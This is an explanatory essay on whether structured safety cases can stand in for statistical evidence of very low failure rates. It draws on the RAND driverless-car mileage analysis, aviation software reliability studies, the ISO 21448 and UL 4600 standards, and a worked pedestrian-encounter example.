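# Can a safety case replace statistical proof of a low failure rate?

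## Why miles cannot prove safety, and what a safety case offers instead

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars, usually before deciding to put a system into service, and researchers now propose them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Safety cases are appealing partly because it is hard to measure how often a system fails when failures are very rare. If the failure is a death on the road or the loss of an airliner, a good system should produce it so rarely that nobody can run the system long enough before release to count any failures.

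Exposure is the amount of real operation (miles, hours, demands, tasks) in which a failure could have occurred and been counted. The failure rate is the probability of the harmful event per unit of exposure. The statistical burden is the exposure needed to show, at a stated confidence level, that the failure rate is below a given bound.

### How many miles without a death

If a fleet of driverless cars has the same chance p of killing someone in every mile, it will complete one mile without a death with probability 1 − p, and n miles with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For very small p, this is almost exactly e^(−pn).

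Now let p be a rate just too high to accept. If the fleet really were that dangerous, how often would it still produce a clean record? To hold that chance down to 5%, set e^(−pn) = 0.05 and solve:

n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here, "95% confidence" means that a fleet with a death rate of p or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the fleet has a 95% probability of being safe, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the fleet before the test.

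The best-known application is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. It uses human drivers as the benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate that they meet the benchmark. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

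At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In a statement reported by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. By the rule of three, 10 million miles without a death would exclude only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the rate for human drivers.

Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it is enough only if there are no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would average one and a half, and would have only about a 22% chance of finishing with none. One death doesn't prove the fleet unsafe, but it raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles.

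Kalra and Paddock also asked how far an imperfect fleet would have to drive to measure its fatality rate. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers is harder. With 5 billion miles, a fleet that really is 20% better has only an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance (the test's "power") to 80% takes 11 billion miles. The 5 billion and 11 billion figures both appear in the RAND report and in the journal version that Kalra and Paddock published later the same year. The 11 billion figure is the better one to use, since few developers would spend two centuries on a test that such a fleet would fail half the time.

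The table gives their results in miles. The benchmark rates in the column heads are per 100 million miles of human driving.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
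| Rate 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Proving a low crash rate takes many miles, and proving a low death rate takes far more. The number also depends on the confidence required and the size of the improvement to be shown. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. Showing that a fleet is only 5% better than human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

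*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two auto-industry models for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That matters for a fleet with two or three deaths on its record, but it hardly affects the figures above, because the two larger ones assume dozens of deaths and the 275 million figure doesn't use the normal distribution.

The assumptions behind the sums are a more serious matter, and they mostly make things worse.

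- **An unchanging vehicle.** Developers fix faults as testing reveals them, which is much of the point of testing. Strictly, the miles before a fix belong to a different car. A developer can reply that the new version is surely no worse than the old one and keep the miles, but then an argument is already doing part of the work.
- **Unchanging conditions.** A clean record on dry suburban streets supports a claim about dry suburban streets.
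- **Independent miles.** A hundred cars running the same software through the same snowstorm do not amount to a hundred separate trials.

The human benchmark also changes over time. Human drivers' death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if a fleet needs decades to prove it is safer than today's drivers, that comparison may be out of date by the time the proof is complete.

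### The same sum for aircraft

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, had worked through this problem long before 2016, for software that controls aircraft and reactors, in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a requirement that the chance of failure over a ten-hour mission be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

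Butler and Finelli then looked for shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the curve reached the target only after the removal of 23 bugs, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of them.

Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But people who solve the same problem tend to make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also can't establish independence at the level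 an aircraft needs, because shared failures could be too rare to appear in a feasible test and still be frequent enough to matter.

They did find an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the same target. The testing time depends on how many decisions a system makes and how quickly engineers can test each one. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second.

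Butler and Finelli called the result "a terrible bind" because it leaves only two options, accepting weaker requirements or no longer trying to establish the strong ones by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar verdict the same year and extended it to arguments from good engineering practice. The RAND study cites neither paper, as Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complained on a mailing list for safety engineers. He was replying to Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who had called the RAND paper dated. Ladkin saw nothing dated in its questions or calculations, and he seems right about the arithmetic. Koopman, however, was concerned that such a calculation has many limits as a basis for calling a vehicle acceptably safe.

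### What a safety case is

If counting miles can't prove that a system is safe, developers need some other reason to believe it is. In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told a congressional subcommittee that there were promising ideas but no accepted method of proving safety. The safety case is the most developed candidate, though it was first developed to address a different problem. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without ever examining whether its own plant was safe. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe, and the reviewer treats it as unsafe until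 convinced.

A small invented example shows the parts. Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle around its campus.

- **Claim:** the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers on the campus loop, in daylight, at up to 15 miles per hour. This is the top-level claim, the statement that everything beneath it is meant to support.
- **Argument:** the main danger is hitting a pedestrian. That can happen only if the shuttle fails to detect the person in time or fails to brake in time. It does neither, so it is safe enough.
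- **Evidence:** in 600 track trials engineers put a dummy in the shuttle's path, and it stopped every time. Brake measurements show that it can stop within 8 metres.

The claim includes limits (daylight, the loop, 15 miles per hour), and the case does not apply outside them. The case depends mostly on its argument, which has to show that hitting a pedestrian is the main danger and that a dummy on an open track is a good enough substitute for a child who runs out from behind a parked van. A reviewer can at least see these steps and challenge them, which is harder to do with a set of test reports alone.

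The rule of three also applies within the safety case. Six hundred clean trials show, at 95% confidence, only that the shuttle misses fewer than one dummy in 200. If someone steps in front of it once a day, it could still hit someone about every seven months. To claim a lower rate, the university has to run more trials or find and defend another reason, such as a second braking system that doesn't fail in the same situations as the first.

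Two standards shape how carmakers build such arguments. The older one, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken camera cable. The other, ISO 21448, covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These occur when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when a camera in perfect order cannot pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Much of what frightens people about driverless cars is of this second kind, and checking for broken parts will not find it. ISO 21448 offers a general framework for the safety argument and guidance on measures. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) judges both standards insufficient for cars that drive themselves without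 constant human supervision, and uses further standards to fill the gap.

UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, says what the safety case for an autonomous product must cover but sets no pass mark for performance. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, its lead technical contributor, explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Most of its 281 pages list things a developer might forget, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. An independent assessor checks the safety case, but may be an employee of the developer. The scope text of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive. A developer can therefore satisfy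 every clause and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to list.

### What it would mean to escape the burden

People who offer safety cases as a way around the burden of statistical proof could be promising any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

The boldest promise is a failure rate with no exposure data behind it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for an AI system whose objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Operation alone would take about 30 million clean years to show that. The sketch relies instead on an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause the harm. (They offer it as an illustration, and do not claim that such a case would be sound.)

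A more modest claim is that a safety case lets a developer rely on far fewer miles of operation. Good design and analysis give some confidence before the first mile, so operation has to supply only the rest.

A developer can also decline to give a number. Uber's head of safety, Nat Beuse, said the company's top-level claim was that its vehicles are "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". That claim contains no bound, so there is no burden of proof to calculate. But then nobody can say whether the cars are safer than human drivers, which was what most people wanted to know. I doubt a developer can avoid a number entirely, because Koopman himself defines "acceptably safe" as an acceptably low rate of loss.

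Four views follow, and they differ over which of these promises a safety case can keep.

The design view is that a developer can establish safety mainly from how the system is built, an analysis of the situations it will meet, and tests chosen to match. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 rest on this working assumption, and Buhl and colleagues apply it to frontier AI. Some supporters of the view state a target failure rate, while others leave it out.

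Butler and Finelli, with Littlewood and Strigini, hold the exposure view, that a claimed failure rate needs operation or realistic testing behind it and that very low rates cannot be established before release. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a reason to distrust claims that rest on analysis instead. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, but the other 10% have a rate of one in a hundred. A passenger on a brand-new model, knowing nothing else, then faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from the small chance that the analysis is wrong.

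The middle view developed from that one, partly through the work of the same people. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good engineering practice is evidence that a system may contain no relevant faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. On this view, an argument supplies prior confidence, the probability given to a claim before anyone counts operational evidence, and failure-free operation then adds to that confidence.

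According to Buhl and colleagues, critics of safety cases, including the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, object that a safety case can give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

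## The case for arguing safety from design and scenarios

Most engineers already do without statistical proof. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, defend safety cases for driverless cars by comparison with skyscrapers. Each skyscraper is unique, so engineers can't measure a failure rate across many copies, and a test mild enough to leave the building standing reveals little about whether it would survive a severe storm. People trust the building because engineers have worked out the forces on it and shown that the frame can bear them.

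Jackson and colleagues concede that a safety case lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing. The result of a drug trial doesn't depend on whether the chemist's theory is right, because the people who run the trial don't need the theory. But they think this independence is also the method's greatest weakness. A tester who ignores the design can't use what the designer knows or aim tests at the weakest points. That is tolerable for faults that turn up every week, but when the concern is a disaster that should almost never happen, testers spend nearly all their effort on situations the system was always going to handle.

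### Building software that engineers can analyse

Software is harder to analyse than steel. Programmers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but Jackson and colleagues report that the proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 10,000 lines, ran to 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. The neural networks that interpret a car's camera images are even harder to verify, because nobody can write down exactly what the right answer is for every image, and a proof needs that specification.

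One approach is to make safety depend on as little software as possible. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, derived from the 747's, that keeps the aircraft within the older plane's limits. Jackson and colleagues propose something similar for cars. Before the car makes a move, its main software must give a small checking program evidence that the move is safe, such as laser readings that show a clear line through the space ahead. The main software may need a neural network to find that evidence, but checking it is easy. If the evidence is missing, the checker blocks the move. The safety case then has to show that the checker, the sensors and the brakes work, and it can leave out the neural network.

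This is the most convincing form of the skyscraper argument, but it covers only part of driving. A checker like this can stop a car from hitting a solid object, but laser readings probably can't prove that the car should give way to a fire engine.

### Koopman's objections to counting miles

Koopman is a leading critic of treating miles driven without a failure as good evidence of safety. Some of his objections are to the assumptions behind the rule of three, and *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and related posts cover them one at a time.

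One assumption behind the statistical proof is that the car stays the same. Koopman, Kane and Black object that if developers fix each fault and carry on counting, no failure ever counts against the car, as long as the developer offers some explanation of how the fault went away. The fix may have missed the real cause, especially if the fix was to retrain a neural network, and it may have introduced a new fault. To rule out both possibilities by driving alone, the developer has to restart the count from zero. RAND's fleet of a hundred cars would need to drive for another 12.5 years after every update.

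The assumption that miles are independent fails whenever something affects the whole fleet at once, such as the clocks going back, or Halloween, when the pavements fill with people who look like nothing in the training data. A fleet could drive safely for most of the year and then fail across the city in one evening, before anyone could send out a fix.

A test fleet can also miss rare situations entirely. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded road data, and 10 billion simulated miles built from those recordings. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. The simulated miles don't help much, because a simulator contains only the kinds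 of situation that somebody knew to put in. Strictly, the problem is that developers can't drive enough test miles. A fleet that really drove tens of billions of miles would meet such events at their natural rate.

Koopman also objects that a clean record doesn't show why the car is safe. A car might avoid a pedestrian because it detected her and steered round her, or it might have failed to detect her and avoided her only because its route planner, which has a random element, happened to pick a path to her left. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that both cars pass the test. A long enough test would expose the car that relied on luck, but the test is never long enough. With only a few thousand trials, it matters a great deal whether the engineers know why the car passed.

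Many people in the industry share these doubts. The social scientist Jack Stilgoe describes two camps, based on 50 interviews from 2019 to 2021 with people who develop, study or make policy for self-driving cars in Britain, the United States and Europe. People in the "safety-in-numbers" camp presume that the technology will make roads safer and look for figures to show it. One investor expected the distance between system failures to reach a hundred million miles in about 16 years. People in the "safety-by-design" camp see a heavy robot moving fast among pedestrians and want to know how anyone could assure its safety. They were more likely to have a background in hardware or safety-critical systems. One asked how you could know that a failure figure was right if you didn't understand the design.

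Stilgoe's interviews show where the two camps disagree, but not which is larger, because he didn't count how many people held each view. One engineer refused to put a neural network in charge of a car because nobody could explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. An AI specialist replied that nobody fully understands vaccines either, and that we use them because the statistics are good. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete understanding. It is weaker for road deaths, because researchers can record enough infections for good statistics within months of starting a vaccine trial, whereas a car company can't record enough deaths before release.

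### How SOTIF sorts scenarios

Developers who can't wait for rare situations to occur have to look for them. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, organises the search by sorting every relevant driving scenario into one of four areas. A scenario is hazardous if it makes the car behave dangerously.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car copes, and engineers have checked | Area 2: engineers know the car may behave dangerously |
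| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car would behave dangerously, and nobody knows |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous areas. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the approach is original because it deals explicitly with scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

One of ISO's examples shows how a scenario moves through the table. An emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car and brakes hard on a motorway. Nobody knows about this at first, so the scenario starts in Area 3. The work then goes roughly as follows.

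1. Engineers list the dangerous things the vehicle could do. Braking for no reason stays on the list because the driver behind can't always stop in time.
2. They decide how often would be too often. As Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain, the standard's worked example takes the distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions and allows false braking no more often than that.
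3. They search for weaknesses in the design and for "triggering conditions", the particular circumstances that set a weakness off. When they discover the problem with the sign, the scenario moves to Area 2.
4. They change the design. They might improve the sensor, restrict where the system operates, or hand control back to the driver. Then they repeat the analysis, because the change may have created a new hazard.
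5. They test the sensors, the planning software and the whole car in the scenarios they know about. If the remaining risk is low enough, the road sign moves to Area 1.
6. They look for scenarios they don't know about by driving on unfamiliar roads, varying the details of simulated situations at random, and running long tests with fleets. Anything they find goes back to step 3.

After release they keep monitoring cars on the road, under a clause that ISO added in 2022.

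Engineers need different evidence to shrink each hazardous area. For the known area, they need to show how often each scenario occurs and how often the car mishandles it. The number of scenarios is therefore a poor measure of progress, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Fixing a thousand rare scenarios may matter less than fixing a single common one.

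Ordinary cars can do much of the searching in the unknown area, which is a big advantage over test driving. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so an event that happens once in 100 million miles happens nearly 30,000 times a year. If enough human-driven cars carry recorders, engineers can collect such events and replay them in simulation. But people tend to slow down before a tight bend, so the recordings seldom show what an automatic system would do if it took the bend at full speed and came upon something lying in the road.

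Searching doesn't show how much risk remains in whatever the engineers failed to find. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that ISO 21448 requires statistical testing for that, and the formula in its annex for the necessary driving distance is the one that gives the rule of three. SOTIF therefore still requires some statistical evidence. Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, assessed ten ways of reducing the test driving, including scenario tests, simulation and redundant sensors. They found serious gaps in all ten and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that their ratings were subjective, but the finding still weighs against eliminating road exposure altogether.

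The saving comes from the known hazards, and it can be enormous.

### The pedestrian behind the parked car

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car into the path of a driverless car once every 100,000 miles. Suppose also that one in ten of the driverless car's failures in this situation kills the pedestrian. The developer wants this hazard to cause less than one death per billion miles.

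The annex to ISO 21448 splits the rate of dangerous behaviour into how often the trigger occurs and how often the car fails when it does. Adding the share of failures that kill gives:

deaths per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter × deaths per failure

With the invented figures, one death per billion miles equals 1/100,000 × f × 1/10, so f, the share of encounters in which the car fails, can be at most 1/1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show this at 95% confidence. A test track running fifty a day would finish in two months.

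| What the developer counts | Exposure needed, with none observed |
|---|---|
| Deaths from this hazard, on the road | 3 billion miles |
| Failures in this situation, on the road | 300 million miles |
| Failures in staged encounters | 3,000 trials |

The best single argument for the design view is that it can greatly shorten testing. Counting failures instead of deaths makes the test ten times shorter. Staging the encounter, rather than driving 100,000 miles to meet one, makes it another 100,000 times shorter. Together they cut the exposure by a factor of a million, and the arithmetic is statistically sound.

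The comparison makes track testing look better than it is. Three billion miles without a death would put an upper limit on the death rate from all hazards, including ones nobody has listed, while the 3,000 trials cover only one hazard. The allowance for that hazard is also quite generous. American drivers' overall rate is about 11 deaths per billion miles, so eleven hazards with the same allowance would add up to that whole rate.

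The trials have to resemble real encounters, too. If all 3,000 used a dummy in neutral clothes, in good light, behind the same van, they would test only one encounter. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine software that has learned from a chance pattern in its training data to use shirt colour to predict whether someone will step into the road. Trials could miss this flaw because a human test planner would never think to vary the shirts.

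The encounter rate and the share of failures that are fatal usually come from data on real roads and have their own uncertainty. If the developer has to estimate the encounter rate as well as the failure rate in the trials, the two chances of error add up. Estimating each rate at 97.5% confidence keeps overall confidence at 95% and raises the number of trials to about 3,700, which is still a modest number.

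### What UL 4600 requires

SOTIF is a way of finding and reducing hazards, and that work is one part of the safety case that UL 4600 covers. The developer has to address topics that UL lists in *Intent and key principles*, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, the reliability of engineering tools and the vehicle's whole life cycle. Each requirement has prompts in four grades, from mandatory to recommended. Developers can skip what doesn't apply to their vehicle, as Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology, but they can't dismiss a hazard without evidence. For example, a safety case is incomplete if the team calls a lightning strike on a moving car unrealistic but has no data to support that.

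The lists grow as people learn. In March 2023 UL published a third edition, which added requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident. That October a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, reject the company's attempt to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. A prompt about moving off after a collision makes it harder for a developer to claim that nobody could have thought of the hazard, though it can't guarantee that the developer will handle it correctly.

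UL 4600 also defines harm more broadly than the older car standards, counting damage to property and the environment as well as injuries. According to Koopman and Widen, carmakers in practice check that no single hazard is too risky and then call the car safe. UL 4600 covers the risk of the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding the separate risks together, which would catch a car whose hazards are each acceptable but whose total risk is not. Its weakness is that the safety case itself sets the level of risk that counts as "safe", so the developer chooses the target and then argues that the car meets it.

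Feedback after release matters most for the argument about mileage. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, and *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines these as measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, the percentage of pedestrians a camera misses is a measurement, and it becomes an indicator when the safety case contains a claim that fails if the camera misses more than, say, 2%. A breach of that threshold means that a claim the developer believed is false.

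In the pedestrian example, suppose the company moves its cars to a busier district, where people step out once in 20,000 miles instead of once in 100,000. If the car still fails once in a thousand encounters, deaths from this hazard would be five times as frequent as the safety case allows, but the company would drive 200 million miles on average before the first one. Counting encounters would reveal the mistake within the first million miles, because there would be about 50 instead of the expected 10, and the company could then slow the cars down. Checking the failure rate takes much longer, since the cars in the old district would need 300 million miles to meet 3,000 pedestrians. Counting near misses can shorten this if they are much more common than collisions.

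Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that after a breach the developer should find the cause and correct the car or the argument, and may have to ground the fleet in the meantime. They want a "live" safety case, which engineers update after every safety-relevant change. A mileage count has to start again after a software update, but engineers with a well-organised argument can see which claims the change affects and collect new evidence for those. They still have to show that the other claims are unaffected, which is harder with a retrained neural network than with a new brake pad.

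### Release before certainty

Some versions of the design view do not claim to prove safety before release. Koopman and Wagner accept, citing Littlewood and Strigini, that brute-force testing cannot establish very high safety. They also accept that a SOTIF search may never find enough of the unknown hazards if there are very many rare ones. After all the affordable analysis and testing, they write, the developer will believe that the car is safe "as far as they know", with error bars that still include unacceptable outcomes.

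Koopman and Wagner would allow self-driving cars to be released without statistical proof of a low failure rate, under an approach they call a "positive trust balance". The developer's best estimate must show acceptable safety, backed by as much testing as is practicable, and the engineering must follow the relevant standards. The company must monitor the cars closely and act on near misses without waiting for deaths, and its safety culture must give outsiders reason to trust that it will. It may not set a low initial bar for safety on the grounds that updates will fix the bugs.

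On this version, supporters of the design view and the exposure view agree almost entirely about what anyone can know on the day of release. They disagree about whether a good argument and a promise to keep watching are enough to put the car on the road, where passengers and passers-by carry the risk while uncertainty about the failure rate falls.

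## The case that every failure rate rests on exposure data

A developer who releases a car before its failure rate is certain may still have to meet a numerical target. If a government allows driverless cars on the road because they should kill fewer people than human drivers do, good engineering alone doesn't show that they will. Some engineers would rather invest in hazard analysis and good design than "make up numbers". Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, agrees that this investment is necessary, but says somebody still has to check whether it is likely to be enough to meet the target.

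*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the general case for this view. Its main example is the requirement that a critical system on an airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a system that only just meets it has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

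### What test hours add

Suppose a new flight-control system runs for 1,000 hours without failing. For an engineer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance of t more clean hours after t₀ clean hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An assessor who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and about a one in a million chance of another billion. To expect an even chance of a billion more, she would need to have already seen a billion.

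Littlewood and Strigini concede that this blank starting point is unrealistic, so they also calculated how confident an engineer must be before a test to reach a given confidence after it. Suppose she can test a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, she must already have given it a 46% chance before the test, and in another, 49.9%.

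The test adds so little because the engineer already expected the system to pass. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, passing a test can multiply confidence in a claim by at most 1/q, where q is the probability of passing as judged beforehand. If she was 99% sure that the system would get through its 1,000 hours, as she ought to be before putting a crew on board, passing can raise her confidence in the one-in-a-billion claim from 50% to at most 50.5%. Her confidence could double only if she had given the system at least a 50% chance of failing, which would have made it too dangerous to fly.

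### Other sources of confidence

Nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from something other than test hours. Littlewood and Strigini went through the candidates.

One is reliability growth modelling, which Butler and Finelli also tried. It extrapolates from the record of failures as bugs are found and fixed. This often works for modest targets, but further testing brings smaller and smaller improvements. In one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Improvement slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

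Another candidate is a good development process. If a method has met the one-in-a-billion requirement on all n of its past projects, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it does so on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of missing the requirement is still one in twelve. Each of those ten systems would also need a vast operating record to show that it succeeded. The new project also has to resemble the old ones, and engineers have no measure of how relevant experience with automatic landing is to flight controls.

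The link between process and failure rate is loose in DO-178B, the long-standing guidelines for airliner software. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby counts 65 objectives for software in the class associated with one failure in 10 million hours. The class associated with one failure in a billion hours, a target a hundred times stricter, has 66 objectives and requires some extra independence in the checking.

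Littlewood and Strigini argue, as Butler and Finelli did, that diverse redundant versions fall short because people make similar mistakes. They add that versions can fail together even if their developers share no mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each of two versions fails on one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, both versions fail on one input in a million. But if all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where each version fails one time in ten, both fail on one input in 10,000. To find out which case applies, engineers have to measure joint failures directly, which takes too long, or rely on the small number of past projects, which isn't enough.

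Proof is the most promising route because it covers every input at once. Littlewood and Strigini worried about errors in proofs but expected better techniques to reduce them greatly. Their more lasting objection is that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs were carrying weight. The requirements called for this delay, so even a correct proof that the software met them would not have prevented the overrun.

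Littlewood and Strigini say that combining these sources helps, though not dramatically. One alternative is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to use separate protection to achieve it. Another alternative, which Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011, is to release the system with limited confidence and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheap computing has moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether those tests are realistic.

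### Where the pedestrian example gets its numbers

The same shift happens in the example of the pedestrian behind the parked car. The developer replaced 3 billion miles of driving with 3,000 staged encounters by multiplying three numbers, each of which needs a source: how often someone steps out, how often the car fails when they do, and how often a failure kills.

The encounter rate of one per 100,000 miles comes from driving logs. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 recorded encounters, or roughly 10 million miles of driving. Ordinary cars with recorders can collect that data cheaply, but the rate applies only to the roads and years the data covers.

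The estimate that one in ten failures is fatal comes from crash records. Measuring that share to within 20% takes about 860 collisions, some 86 of them fatal. A driverless fleet that just met the target would have one such collision every 100 million miles, so the developer has to use the figure for human drivers. But a human driver who sees the pedestrian late may still brake before the impact, while a car that never detects her may not brake at all. If three in ten of the driverless fleet's collisions are fatal, the true death rate is triple the calculated one, even if the other two numbers are right.

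The staged trials are valid only if the car behaves on the track as it does on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use invented figures to show how to check this for a simulator. A car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails their test, which requires 95% confidence that the two true rates are within two percentage points. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

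Zhao and colleagues warn that such a check reveals little when failures are rare. In the pedestrian example, the car may fail in only 0.1% of encounters, so a tolerance of two percentage points is useless. A car that fails at exactly the 0.1% limit would get through 500 real encounters without a failure about 61% of the time. Confirming the 0.1% limit on the road would take 3,000 real encounters, or 300 million miles of driving, which the staged trials were meant to replace.

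A developer can avoid this by comparing something that can be measured in every encounter, such as the distance at which the car first detects the pedestrian. A few hundred real encounters would then reveal a large mismatch. But the developer would still have to argue that matching detection distances imply matching failure rates, and that argument could be wrong.

Finally, the list of hazards has to be complete. Zhao and colleagues calculate the overall failure probability by multiplying each scenario type's failure probability by its share of real operation, then adding the results. If the list omits a type of scenario that cars encounter, the total leaves out any failures in those scenarios.

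| What the calculation needs | Where it comes from | Exposure behind it | What happens to the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters per mile | Driving logs | About 10 million miles | Moved to ordinary cars, and much smaller |
| Failures per encounter | Staged trials | 3,000 trials | Saved, if the trials match the road |
| Match between trials and road | Comparison with real encounters | 300 million miles if checked directly | Returns, unless an argument replaces it |
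| Deaths per failure | Crash records | About 860 collisions | Moved to human drivers |
| No hazard missing | Experience | 3 billion miles without a death from an unlisted hazard | Unchanged |

Staging mainly saves the long drive between one pedestrian and the next. Most of the other exposure is still needed, but it can come from miles that human drivers have already covered. That is a great advantage, because nobody has to risk a new car to collect them. The exposure view allows such borrowed figures, but somebody must show that they fit the new car, and mistakes multiply. If each of the three numbers is half its true value, the real death rate is eight times the calculated one. Strigini objects that building up a risk estimate from a system's parts requires accurate knowledge of too many things.

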